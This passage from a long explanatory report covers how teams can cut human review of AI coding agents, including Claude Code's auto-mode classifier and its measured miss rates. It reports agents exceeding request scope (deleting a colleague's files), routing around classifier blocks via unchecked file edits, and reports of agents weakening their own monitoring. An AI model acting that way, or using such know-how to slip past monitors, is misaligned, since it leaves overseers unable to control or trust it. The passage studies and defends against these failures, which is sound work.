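All these numbers assume that the expert is always right. If reviewers catch only 70% of bad outputs, 59 clean judgments show only that the error rate is below 7.1%, because 70% of 7.1% is 5%. Showing that it is below 5% would take 85 clean judgments. With the 13.6% catch rate from Anthropic's permission-prompt trial, 59 approvals would rule out only error rates above about 37%. A team should measure what share of planted errors its reviewers catch before relying on their judgments to remove review.

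The financial study doesn't test this assumption, because no panel of experts judged the answers. An automatic grader assigned the labels, which were then reviewed using OpenAI's coding agent Codex and, in ambiguous cases, by one researcher. That review changed 45,275 of the 84,950 labels from "incorrect" to "correct". The study is good evidence about the statistics but provides little evidence about how dependable human judgments would be.

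Outputs also need to be independent. If 59 pull requests come from six projects, and an agent that misunderstands a project gets every pull request in it wrong, the team has only six independent observations. If all six are correct, they rule out only error rates above 39%. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, simulated comparisons of eight equally good systems on ten tasks from each of 40 code repositories. Treating the tasks as independent produced at least one false difference between systems in 18.8% of simulations. Grouping them by repository cut that to 3.5%. Chatrath and colleagues recommend grouping cases by patient, customer or site.

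The binomial test also counts a misspelt heading and a deleted database as one error each. A team can set a second, lower limit for severe errors, but this soon becomes impractical because a limit of one in 1,000 takes 2,995 judgments with no severe errors. It makes more sense to keep reviewing actions that could cause severe damage, or to remove the agent's ability to perform them.

### Looking at the results more than once

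Extending the sample after finding an error makes a bad rule more likely to pass. Suppose a team finds one error in its first 59 judgments, judges 34 more to use the standard for 93, and then judges another 31 to use the standard for 124. Each standard is sound by itself, but with three chances, a rule with a 5% error rate would pass 9.3% of the time instead of 5%. The team should either fix the sample size beforehand or plan when it will check the results and divide the 5% chance of passing such a rule among those checks. With three planned checks, the first requires 80 clean judgments instead of 59.

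People who want to check a running total whenever they like need an "always-valid" interval, which is wide enough to hold across every check. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 streams of up to 3,000 tasks, checking after each task. Ordinary 95% intervals contained the true success rate at every check in only 53.5% of streams, compared with 99.5% for always-valid intervals. The always-valid intervals were wider on average at the end, so a team that can commit to a fixed sample size will usually need fewer judgments.

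Workflows have the same problem inside each task. An agent that keeps revising a wrong answer gives the verifier repeated chances to score it highly by mistake. In *When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (May 2026), Cho and Sun propose collecting wrong answers that received high scores and comparing each new score with that pool. A score that few of the wrong answers reached adds to a running total of evidence, while a more common score reduces it. The workflow releases an answer only when the total reaches ten times its starting value. If the workflow can't solve the task, the total shouldn't grow on average, so the chance that it ever gets that high is at most 10%.

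The method was tested on programming problems, with 30 visible tests for scoring and 70 hidden ones to determine whether a program was correct. On 30 problems that the model never solved in ten attempts, the method released no answers, while a rule that released answers when the model seemed confident released them on 77% of the problems. On the 148 problems the model solved at least once, the method released an answer 77% of the time, and every released answer was correct.

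The guarantee limits how often the workflow releases an answer on tasks it cannot solve, but not the error rate among released answers. It also assumes that after earlier high scores, another undeserved high score is no more likely than the pool suggests. One of the paper's examples casts doubt on that assumption. A wrong program got the same score of 0.967 in all ten rounds, and the evidence grew by about 18.5% each time, to 5.5. At that rate, the evidence would have passed the release threshold of ten in round 14. The round limit prevented the release, so a team that uses this method should keep that limit low and avoid counting a repeated answer as new evidence.

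*Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut, 2026) uses complete past runs, with answers already known to be right or wrong, to limit the expected share of accepted answers that are wrong. Each attempt can depend on earlier ones in any way, but the past runs must be independent of each other and come from the same workflow as the new run.

### After a model update

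A new model version breaks that condition, and Cho and Sun's guarantee also applies only while the generator and verifier stay fixed. Teams have reason not to keep an old release rule even when the new agent is better. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) studied 35 public submissions of a coding agent on 250 software tasks, with AI judges deciding whether each repair worked. More capable agents failed less often, but for a given task the judges were more likely to accept their failures. A score threshold that kept out the old version's mistakes may therefore let the new version's through.

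When Li corrected the judges' verdicts on a new version using error rates measured on the old one, the average error in the estimated difference between versions rose from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points. He recommends having people check current outputs from both versions on the same tasks.

The team can keep its release rule as a candidate, but needs to test it on a new sample of the new version's outputs. If it tests only that rule, it again needs 59, 93 or 124 judgments. The hypothetical team that reviews 18 pull requests a day would need three to seven working days to collect them, and the new version's work should go through normal review until then. Changes to the prompt, the tools or the kind of task also call for a new test. A team whose supplier changes models every few weeks may lose much of its savings to retesting, which is a reason to ask for a fixed version.

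### Auditing work after release

Even without an update, the work can change after approval, and the change will go unnoticed if nobody reads the outputs. Random audits give a continuing estimate of how many released outputs are bad. If a team releases 1,000 outputs a month, reviews 100 at random and finds three bad, it can estimate that 30 of the 1,000 were bad, with a 95% interval of about 6 to 85. If targeted review had stopped another 40 bad outputs before release, it would have caught an estimated 40 out of 70, or 57%.

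Auditing some groups more heavily can improve the estimate, but checking the same number from each group is often a mistake. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) divided a model's exam answers into groups by its stated confidence and estimated its overall accuracy from 200 checked answers. The typical error was 4.56 percentage points when each group got the same number of checks and 2.46 when larger groups got proportionally more. A plain random sample of 200 would have had an error of about 2.8 points, so the equal split was worse than not grouping the answers at all, because too many of the checks went to tiny groups.

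When a team has a rough idea of each group's error rate p, it gets the most precise estimate by allocating audits in proportion to each group's size times √(p(1 − p)). Groups with less certain outcomes therefore get more audits for their size. Ameur and colleagues add a minimum audit rate for every group, because the team may wrongly guess that a group is safe and can't correct that guess without auditing the group.

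People also review some outputs because software has flagged them. The team can combine these reviews with the random audit by weighting each bad output by one divided by its chance of being reviewed. In this invented month, people review every flagged output and a random sample of the others:

| Group | Outputs | Reviewed | Found bad | Weight | Estimated bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 50 | 50 | 15 | 1 | 15 |
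| Risky but not flagged | 150 | 20 | 2 | 7.5 | 15 |
| Routine | 800 | 50 | 1 | 16 | 16 |

The estimate is 46 bad outputs in 1,000, or 4.6%. Without weights, the team would conclude from 18 bad outputs in 120 reviews that 15% of its work was bad. The flags caught only 15 of the estimated 46. The estimate is uncertain, since a second bad routine output in the sample would have raised it by another 16. The weights work only if the team sets each output's chance of being reviewed beforehand and keeps to it. If a reviewer skips a long pull request, the team no longer knows what weight to give the others.

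An AI judge can make the estimate more precise by predicting the result for every output, while the random audits correct for its mistakes. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tested this with audits of 5%, 10% and 15% of items. The intervals remained valid even when the judges shared the same errors, because validity depends on selecting the audited items at random. A poor judge only makes the method less efficient. However, using a judge doesn't always reduce the number of human labels needed. Choi and colleagues examined a related approach, in which people check a sample only to measure the judge's error rates. It needed fewer human labels than a plain random audit in just 6 of 56 pairings of models and judges.

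Random audits are weakest on rare failures. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent work a week, and people review about 50 of them. Those reviews can show how many flags are justified, but not how many bad transcripts the monitors miss. If people instead read 50 random unflagged transcripts and found nothing wrong, they could rule out only failure rates above about 6%. To rule out a rate of one in 10,000, they would need to read about 30,000 transcripts without finding a failure. For failures that rare, planting known examples takes far less work and can show what the monitors miss, although it can't show how often real failures occur.

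## Using automated checks and the agent's own questions to reduce human review

Software can check every action an agent takes and pass only the suspicious ones to a person. The number of alerts that the person then has to handle is:

alerts = N·(p·t + (1 − p)·f)

Here N is the number of actions, p is the base rate of bad ones, t is the check's catch rate and f is its false-stop rate. Suppose agents take 100,000 actions, 0.1% of them bad, and the check catches 93% of the bad actions and stops 0.4% of the good ones. The check raises about 493 alerts, 93 real and about 400 false, and misses seven bad actions. Spending five minutes on each alert would take about 41 hours, compared with 833 hours to read every action for 30 seconds.

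These numbers are only illustrative. Anthropic has reported a 7% miss rate and a 0.4% false-stop rate for auto mode in Claude Code, but those two rates come from separate tests of different versions, and the 0.1% is a guess.

Good actions outnumber bad ones by 999 to one, so fewer than one alert in five is real even though the check rarely stops a good action. If 1% of the actions were bad, the same check would raise 1,326 alerts, and 70% of them would be real. A team that sees mostly false alerts may therefore have well-behaved agents rather than a poor check.

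Letting a reviewer overrule alerts can't raise the catch rate. If she upholds 80% of the correct alerts, the team stops 74 of the 100 bad actions instead of 93. Her contribution is to release good actions that the check stopped. She may be more accurate on alerts than she would be on the full stream, because bad actions are much more common among the alerts. But she never sees the seven bad actions that raised no alert, so the team still needs random audits or planted errors to learn about such misses.

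### How Claude Code's auto mode works

Auto mode first sorts actions by type. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, read-only actions run unchecked, and so do edits to files inside the project, because people can review those edits later through version control. Most other actions, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services, go to the classifier, which is a second AI model.

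The classifier works in two stages. The first stage gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. Only the actions it flags reach the second stage, where the model reasons before it decides. In Anthropic's early tests, the first stage alone stopped 8.5% of ordinary actions, and the two together stopped 0.4%. The second stage raised the miss rate on dangerous actions from 6.6% to 17%. At those rates, adding the second stage to the 100,000-action example would remove about 8,100 false alerts and let ten more bad actions through. The 17% comes from only 52 real cases, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%.

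The classifier reads the user's messages, the agent's commands and the project's standing instructions. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't argue for its own action. It also removes the results that tools return, because an attacker could hide instructions in them. (A separate scan looks for such instructions and warns the agent.) Without those results, if the agent cancels job "abc123", the classifier can't tell whether the agent found that job in a search or made up the ID. However, the classifier did worse on the test set of dangerous actions when Anthropic also gave it the explanations and results.

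More than twenty default rules tell the classifier what to block. They cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unknown code or services, and bypassing review or interfering with other people's work. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* describes how these rules combine with the ones an organisation sets itself:

| Rule | What happens when an action matches it |
|---|---|
| Deny rule | Claude Code blocks the action before the classifier reads it, whatever the user asked for |
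| Ask rule | A person always gets a permission prompt |
| Hard deny | The classifier blocks the action, whatever the user asked for |
| Soft deny | The classifier blocks the action unless an exception applies or the user described that exact action |

The built-in hard deny covers sending code or secrets to outside parties. A user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand. A user can override a soft deny by asking for the specific action. Asking the agent to "clean up the repo" doesn't permit a force-push, which overwrites the shared history, but asking it to "force-push this branch" does.

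Hard and soft denies can fail because they are written in ordinary language that a model has to interpret. Deny rules match the command itself, so they are safer for blocking anything that must never happen. An instruction in the conversation, such as "don't push until I review", is weaker than either because Claude Code may drop the instruction when it shortens a long conversation.

The classifier doesn't accept rule changes from a project's own settings files, because a downloaded project could then add its own exceptions. Similar care makes sense with the agent, because ABC News reported in October 2026 that AI agents have sometimes weakened their own monitoring.

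When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the refusal and an instruction to find a safer way. A person normally hears about it only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, when the permission prompts return. If nobody is at the screen, Claude Code ends the session instead. If the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of good actions, an agent would need about 5,000 of them to reach twenty blocks by chance, so a return to prompts usually means that the agent keeps trying something risky or that the classifier lacks some fact about the company's systems.

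Auto mode therefore saves more human time than the alert formula implies. If the 100,000 actions came from 1,000 sessions, there would be about one block for every two sessions, and few of the 493 alerts would reach anyone. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an alternative that an engineer at the robotics company Nuro had begun to build. A small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent sensitive ones to a person on Slack. If the other 10% all went to people, the same 100,000 actions would produce 10,000 messages. But a person would see each of those actions, whereas in auto mode an agent can respond to a block by trying another route to the same result.

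### Anthropic's evidence for auto mode

According to Vorwerck, Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. At the payroll company Gusto, about 10% of session transcripts since mid-May included at least one blocked action. Neither figure measures whether the classifier blocked the right actions.

Apart from the trial with paid testers, the most direct evidence on misses comes from a two-week exercise with the safety company Apollo Research, which inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the repository, after which the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

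That figure combines attacks Anthropic had studied with others it had never seen. On the unseen attacks, the improved classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. If the earlier version also missed 12% of the unseen attacks, the improved one would miss about 8%, so most of the improvement seems to carry over to new attacks. But Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, and Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use.

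In another test, Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts to attack three Claude models in auto mode with malicious instructions hidden in web pages and other material the agent reads. None succeeded. This is weak evidence that auto mode's classifier stops such attacks, because the models resisted almost all of them without it. Only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Claude models with no permission checks.

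In Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions, described earlier, serious unrequested harm appeared in 2.4% of auto-mode sessions and 6.3% of manually approved ones. Users choose the mode to suit the work, so this difference doesn't show that auto mode caused less harm. One Gusto engineer whom Vorwerck interviewed turns off auto mode and checks each action himself when he works on production infrastructure. If many users do the same, manual sessions will include more work in which a mistake can damage a production system, and they would show more serious harm even if both modes were equally good at preventing it.

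Flagging can also distort the comparison. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, 60 of them seriously harmful, and the safety systems flagged every harmful one. If the systems flagged 952 manual sessions and 2,500 auto-mode sessions overall, the seriously harmful share of flagged sessions would be 6.3% in manual mode and 2.4% in auto mode, even though the two modes were equally harmful. To measure the effect of auto mode, Anthropic would have to assign the mode at random and count harm across all sessions, including unflagged ones.

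### Tests with ambiguous requests

Anthropic warned at launch, in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, that the classifier might allow risky actions when it was unclear what the user wanted. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested that weakness in April with a benchmark, AmPermBench. Its 128 requests ask an agent to delete old branches, cancel jobs, restart services or remove stored files. Each request has a fixed list of targets the agent may change, but the wording often leaves the limits unclear. For example, a request may mention "the stale jobs" in a range of tickets when only some of those jobs belong to the user.

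| Actions counted | Bad actions allowed | Good actions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 that changed something | 115 of 142 (81%) | 22 of 111 (20%) |
| The 160 that the classifier read | 64 of 91 (70%) | 22 of 69 (32%) |

The classifier stopped 30% of the bad actions it checked and 32% of the good ones, so on these tasks it was about as accurate as chance at separating them (d′ ≈ 0). Agents safely completed 32.8% of the tasks with auto mode and 29.7% with no permission checks.

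The other 93 actions were file edits, which auto mode allows without a check by the classifier, and 51 of them were bad. When an agent couldn't find the usual command for removing a stored file, it often edited the list of files directly. The agent wasn't trying to avoid the check, but the edit had the same effect as a command that the classifier would have read. This gap matters most for teams that keep live settings or records in project files.

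Ji and colleagues say their results don't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets close together. They ran one model once per request in simulated systems, and a second model judged the actions. A person checked 50 of these judgments and agreed with 44. *Shall We Approve?*, which describes the rival system mentioned earlier, also reported poor results for auto mode, but its test replaced Anthropic's classifier model with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, so the 62.7% harm rate doesn't describe the product Anthropic ships.

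Later versions still perform poorly on such requests. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same 128 tasks on newer versions of Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. The automatic checks allowed 54% of the out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 93% in Codex and 80% in Qwen Code. But 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that appeared nowhere in the request or in anything the agent had read. In one case, a user asked the agent to delete old files without saying whose, and the agent deleted a colleague's.

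Even when nobody has stated a rule against an action, Anthropic instructs the classifier to treat whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised. One of its examples of what auto mode should block is an agent that guesses which job "cancel my job" refers to. In the April test, auto mode allowed 17 of 32 out-of-scope actions in the job-cancellation tasks. Similarly, in most of the misses Anthropic examined in its own data, the classifier had identified the danger but treated a vague request as permission.

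Yang and colleagues then added one statement to each request, naming whose items the agent could change and where. They resubmitted the recorded actions to the same checks:

| Product | Bad actions allowed: original request | Scope stated | Good actions stopped: original request | Scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

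The percentages are rough, since Claude Code's check missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 bad actions on three occasions. But the improvement is far larger than that variation, and both kinds of error fell.

Stronger models didn't help in the same way. Codex's check allowed 77 of 84 bad actions with its usual model and 82 with a stronger one. Switching Claude Code's check to Opus 5.5 cut the bad actions it missed from 10 to 1. But this was only because the model refused to answer at the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, false stops rose from 23 to 134.

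The statement of scope also helped the agents. When they repeated all the tasks with it, none of the 384 runs included an out-of-scope action, and the share of tasks that Claude Code finished correctly rose from 25% to 94%. The hypothetical team with 60 pull requests a day might spend a minute per task writing such a statement, or an hour a day, compared with ten hours approving every action. But the researchers took theirs from the benchmark's answer key, so the statements were always complete and correct. The study didn't test incomplete statements, which a busy developer will sometimes write by forgetting a rule.

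Some errors remained even when the statements were complete. A command to cancel a job may contain only a number, and the owner's name may appear only in an earlier search result, which Claude Code's classifier can't read. In a standardised version of the check that the researchers ran on nine models, the models missed 60% of bad job cancellations when the scope was stated. Adding the search results cut that to 4%. Hiding tool results protects the classifier from planted instructions, but also hides facts the classifier needs to apply a clear rule.

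These results support Anthropic's advice to keep human review for high-stakes production changes. In the April test's high-impact environments, the checks stopped 35% of good actions, compared with 9% in the low-impact ones, and still missed 75% of bad actions. A team can follow the advice and keep using auto mode by writing ask rules for the few commands that touch production, so that the reviewer is prompted only for those commands.

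### Automated code review at OpenAI

Automated checks can also review finished work. In the talk *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz (2025) reported that OpenAI's code-review model reviews every pull request in the company's internal repositories. More than 80% of developers' reactions to it were positive. This suggests that its comments are usually worth reading, but the reactions don't measure how many bugs it misses, because developers can only react to the comments it makes.

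Developers will ignore a reviewer that comments too much. When OpenAI asked GPT-5 to list every possible problem in a change, it found more real problems but raised many false alarms. Trębacz proposes posting a comment only if its expected benefit exceeds the cost of checking it plus the expected cost of being wrong. Suppose a real bug would cost $100 and checking a comment takes five minutes at $1.50 a minute. The comment is worth posting if it has more than a 7.5% chance of being right. If a wrong comment also leads to an hour of wasted work, the threshold rises to 51%.

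It can be hard to tell which of the model's comments are right. OpenAI hired experienced engineers to grade them, but the engineers struggled to assess code they didn't maintain. Trębacz sometimes dismissed a comment on her own code, then realised after an hour's investigation that the model had been correct. Her team therefore also tracks whether developers change their code in response to the comments.

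The reviewer did much better when it could read the whole repository and use tools than when it saw only the changed lines. A changed function may look correct and still break code elsewhere that depends on it. Auto mode's classifier did better with less to read, but the text Anthropic removed included the agent's arguments for its own actions, whereas the rest of the repository is evidence about whether the code works.

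Trębacz has begun to see developers treat the model's approval as proof that code is safe to release. Whether this does harm depends on how the model compares with the human review it replaces. Suppose people catch 70% of bugs, the model catches 80%, and they miss bugs independently of each other. Together they miss 6%. If people review less carefully and catch only half as many bugs (35%), the combined miss rate rises to 13%, and if they stop reviewing altogether, it rises to 20%. That is still better than the 30% that people missed by themselves, but the team has lost most of the improvement it got from adding the model.

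### Errors that the author and the checker share

The code writer and code reviewer in Trębacz's talk are part of the same Codex model. She worries that the writer could, by default, produce code that gets past the reviewer, without intending to deceive. If the model is wrong about how a library handles dates, for example, it may write a bug and later approve it for the same reason.

If the checker can't recognise a share s of the author's errors, and misses a share m of the rest, then:

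share missed = s + (1 − s)·m

If m is 7% and the checker shares none of the author's errors, it misses 7% of them. If it shares 20% of them, it misses 25.6%. Running the same model a second time lowers that only to about 20.4%, even if the second run is otherwise independent, because both runs miss the shared errors.

Trębacz gives no estimate of s for Codex. In the study by Yang and colleagues, one product, Qwen Code, used the same model as agent and checker. Its miss rate of 80% fell between those of the two products that used different models. But each product checked only its own agent's actions, so the comparison is weak evidence about shared errors.

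The study does show that different models can also share errors because they all lack the same facts. When nine models judged the same actions without a statement of scope, their miss rates ranged from 29%, for the setup that best separated good actions from bad ones, to 87%. Misses fell in every setup when the scope was stated. Buying a checker from a different company wouldn't have solved the problem.

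A team can measure how often two checks miss the same errors by running both on bad work that people or later failures have exposed. If each check misses 10% and their errors are unrelated, about 1% will get past both. If 8% gets past both, the second check catches only 2% that the first missed. Checks that use different evidence, such as running the program or comparing a total with the bank's own record, are less likely to repeat the agent's mistake than another model reading the same text. Training a classifier on people's past interventions may also help. Human reviewers won't necessarily catch what automated checks miss. For example, Anthropic's paid testers caught very few of the commands that auto mode missed.

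### When agents stop to ask

Sometimes the cheapest check is for the agent to ask a question before it acts. At $1.50 a minute, a two-minute answer costs $3. A wrong guess might cost $30, for a 20-minute review of work that the reviewer then rejects, so the question is worth asking if the guess has more than a 10% chance of being wrong. The threshold is higher if the person is away and the delay matters.

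In February 2026, Anthropic reported that on the most complex tasks Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it. A summary of the study by the software company Cosmic gives the figures as 16.4% and 7.1% of turns. The reasons for stopping were mixed, so the higher rate doesn't necessarily show that agents recognise their own uncertainty. According to Darwin AI's *How much freedom do we give AI agents*, 35% of the stops offered a choice between approaches, 21% sought diagnostic information and 13% were about vague requests. Many of these stops are a normal part of working together and don't mean that the agent had noticed a danger.

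Baumann and colleagues found that Claude Code asked for clarification in about 3% of turns in their *SWE-chat* data, and that users interrupted it slightly more often than that. They were surprised that the 3% was so far below Anthropic's 16.4%. Part of the explanation may be that Anthropic's figure covers only the hardest tasks, while the 3% is an average over all tasks. The users also differed, and the two teams may have counted questions differently. Users in *SWE-chat* corrected the agent roughly 15 times as often as it asked them for clarification.

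In the AmPermBench tasks, an agent that asked "Only your files, or everyone's?" might have learned one of the missing rules before it deleted anything. Yang and colleagues recommend that systems ask when the scope is unclear, but they didn't measure how often agents would need to ask or how much time it would take.

Developers can train agents to ask more questions. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* describes placing Claude in ambiguous situations during training and rewarding it for pausing instead of assuming. It also notes that an agent that stops at every possible question loses most of the independence that makes it useful.

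Recognising a problem doesn't guarantee that an agent will stop. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, gave seven agents questions to answer with a search tool that sometimes returned irrelevant text. Where the researchers recorded the agents' judgments, the agents called a failing tool's results useless 97% to 100% of the time. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents stopped searching and answered at most 7% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached that point on 284 questions and stopped to answer only one. When the researchers made it answer then, it got 114 right.

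Giving the agents more information or instructions didn't reliably fix this. When they knew how many steps they had, the smaller models kept searching until the last step, and doubling the limit roughly doubled their searches with a failing tool without improving their answers. When given a written rule to stop after five useless results, models followed it only partly or not at all. Agents stopped based on the evidence only when the surrounding software enforced the rule by leaving them no option except to answer. Every model then succeeded more often with a failing tool.

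The study tested several small models on factual questions and made agents answer from memory instead of asking a person. Still, a production team could use the same method if its software counted the results an agent calls useless and alerted someone when the count reached a limit. The team would need to test the limit on its own work, because a very low one could interrupt agents that were about to fix the problem themselves.

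## Recording decisions to stop an agent and learning from them

Whenever a reviewer refuses a permission prompt, sends back a plan or presses Esc, the software can save that decision and later use it to train an automated check or the agent itself. The data cost little extra because the reviewer's time is already paid for, and they come from real work. They can also cover problems that no test checks for. An agent may pass every test and still break a rule that the developer gave it. Broken rules of this kind were the most common complaint in the sessions that Tang and colleagues examined.

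*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) uses the example of a robot that someone switches off in a panic to prevent a disaster. The robot should infer that its next move would have been terrible and avoid that move in future. Stops are also rare, and a rare event carries more information, in the information-theory sense, than a common one. But that may have little to do with whether the person was right to stop the agent.

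### How surprising a stop is

Information theory measures the surprise of an event in bits, as −log₂ of its probability. The result of a fair coin toss carries one bit. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, so:

refusal: −log₂ 0.03 = 5.06 bits

approval: −log₂ 0.97 = 0.04 bits

Averaged over approvals and refusals, a decision on a prompt carries 0.19 bits. Users reject 39% of plans, so a rejection carries 1.36 bits and an approval 0.71, for an average of 0.96. A refused prompt therefore carries more information than a rejected plan, but the average decision on a plan carries about five times as much as the average decision on a prompt.

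Stops are also slow to collect because they are rare. A team would need about 33,000 prompts to get 1,000 refusals, but only about 2,600 plans to get 1,000 rejections. Stops may become rarer as agents improve. Anthropic reports that between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session inside the company fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

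Surprise is a poor guide to where a team should look for data because it depends only on how often reviewers refuse, whatever their reasons. A reviewer who refused 3% of prompts at random would still produce 5.06 bits per refusal. If a prompt takes 15 seconds to review and a plan takes three minutes, prompts yield 0.78 bits per minute and plans only 0.32, so this measure would favor hurried prompts.

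### Whether a stopped action was really bad

To find out what a decision reveals about the action, the team has to compare how often people make that decision about bad actions and about ordinary ones:

odds that the action is bad, after the decision = odds before × (rate for bad actions / rate for ordinary actions)

Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, and users refuse 3% of prompts in ordinary work. At those rates, a refusal multiplies the odds that a command is dangerous by about 4.5 (0.136 / 0.03). An approval barely lowers those odds, multiplying them by about 0.89 (0.864 / 0.97).

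If 1% of all actions are bad, 4.4% of refused actions and 0.9% of approved ones are bad. A team that labelled every refused action "bad" would mislabel about 96% of them.

The two rates come from different groups, paid testers and ordinary users, so the multiplier of 4.5 is only an illustration. The users' prompts also include some bad requests, and the testers' refusal rate for harmless prompts is unknown. The multiplier would be 13.6 if the testers refused 1% of harmless prompts, and less than 1.4 if they refused 10%.

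With the same figures and 1% of actions bad, each decision carries 0.20 bits of information in total, but only 0.0015 bits about whether the action is bad (the mutual information). If a reviewer caught 70% of bad actions and still refused 3% of ordinary ones, each decision would carry 0.026 bits about whether the action is bad, 17 times as much, while the total would rise only to 0.23 bits. The value of stop data therefore depends much more on how carefully people review than on how rarely they stop something.

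### What a stop reveals about preferences

Even a careful decision to stop an agent leaves out a lot of information. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that is designed to do what is best for a human but is uncertain of the value, U, of the action it is considering. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of zero, or wait and let the human decide. The main result is that the robot has a reason to leave its off switch working. A rational human allows the action only when U is at least zero, so waiting protects the robot from its own mistakes.

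Suppose, with invented figures, that an action has an 80% chance of gaining $10 and a 20% chance of losing $30. Acting at once is worth $2 on average. Waiting for a rational human to review the action is worth $8, because she approves it if it is good and stops it if it is bad. If she instead approves 97% of good actions and stops only 13.6% of bad ones, waiting is worth $2.58, only $0.58 more than acting at once.

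If a rational human stops the robot, the robot learns that U is negative, meaning the action was worse than doing nothing. It doesn't learn how much worse, or what it should have done instead.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a human who makes mistakes, mostly when little is at stake:

chance of allowing the action = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

When β is close to zero, she almost never errs. As β grows, her decisions approach a coin toss, so a stop carries less and less information about U. But however large β gets, she stops a harmful action at least half the time. The testers' 13.6% is far below that, so this kind of error can't explain their decisions. They seem to have approved by default, probably without weighing the command.

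In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), the human also knows the value of the action, and only the robot is uncertain. A real reviewer may not know it. A developer asked to approve an unfamiliar script, for example, may know less about its effects than the agent does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

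Jeon and colleagues extend the idea to work with many steps. They treat any feedback as a choice and ask what options the person had and what robot behaviour each option would have led to. For a stop, the options are to press the button or do nothing. Pressing it leads to the run so far followed by inactivity, and doing nothing leads to the run the robot would have completed. The stop then implies:

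value of the halted run ≥ value of the continued run

A correction is more informative than a stop because the person picks it from all the changes she could have made. But it is easy to misjudge which options she was choosing between when she stopped the agent, since nobody wrote them down. A developer who presses Esc may intend to rewrite her prompt and start again. If so, she prefers a fresh start to the current run, but she might well have let the run continue if the only alternative had been to abandon the task.

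Jeon and colleagues also suggest learning from which type of feedback a person chooses. If someone switches a robot off instead of correcting it, that choice suggests stopping was the better response. In a coding tool, though, the person may simply have had no time to type a correction.

In a simulation where a robot chose which feedback to request, demonstrations were the most useful early on, when it knew little about the person's goals, and comparisons were better later for fine adjustments. A stop is a comparison between halting and continuing. If the result carries over to agents, stops would be better for refining an agent that already does its job fairly well than for teaching it a new job.

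### Learning from "this is wrong"

If an agent has ten possible next steps, and each is equally likely to be the only right one, telling it that one step is wrong gives it 0.15 bits of information, while naming the right step gives it 3.3 bits.

*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) quantifies how useful such negative answers are for measuring a model's accuracy. The method is for questions that cross several specialities, where no single expert knows the answer. A cardiologist may be sure that a case isn't heart disease without knowing what it is. For each multiple-choice question, the researchers pick one option at random and ask an expert in that option's field whether it is correct. Most replies are "no", and each "no" rules out one option.

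If the model avoids the ruled-out option in a share q of questions with K options, its estimated accuracy is:

accuracy = (K − 1)·q − (K − 2)

With four options and q = 90%, the accuracy is 70%. The correction is necessary because a wrong answer often avoids the ruled-out option by luck. That luck also makes the estimate noisier, so matching the precision of n ordinary labels takes this many negative ones:

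n × (1 + (K − 2) / accuracy)

A negative label identifies one wrong option, while an ordinary label gives the correct answer. If a model is 80% accurate, estimating its accuracy equally precisely takes 3.5 times as many negative labels as ordinary ones when questions have four options, and 11 times as many when they have ten. On the general-knowledge test MMLU-Pro, accuracy estimates from 300 ordinary labels had a standard deviation of 2.4 percentage points, compared with 8.0 for 300 negative labels.

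The researchers choose the option for these labels at random, whereas a reviewer who stops an agent judges the step it actually proposed. A reliable verdict is therefore as good as an ordinary label for measuring accuracy, because the team only needs to know whether the agent was right. For teaching the agent what to do, a stop has the same weakness as these labels, because rejecting one step leaves all the others open.

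Negative labels can still guide improvement. Yin and colleagues used them to score candidate designs in an automatic search for better AI workflows, and the resulting systems beat hand-designed ones on science, mathematics and medical questions. But they generated the labels from known answers, so they didn't test labels from real experts, who may be busy or mistaken. Real work also rarely comes with a fixed list of options. Yin and colleagues suggest debugging as an exception, because engineers responsible for different components can each confirm that a fault isn't in theirs.

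### What robots have learned from interventions

Robotics researchers have more experience training on human stops, usually where the person takes over the controls. *RLIF* (2023) describes a method that takes its reward signal from the expert's decision about when to intervene. The expert doesn't have to be nearly perfect at the task, and nobody has to write a formula to measure success.

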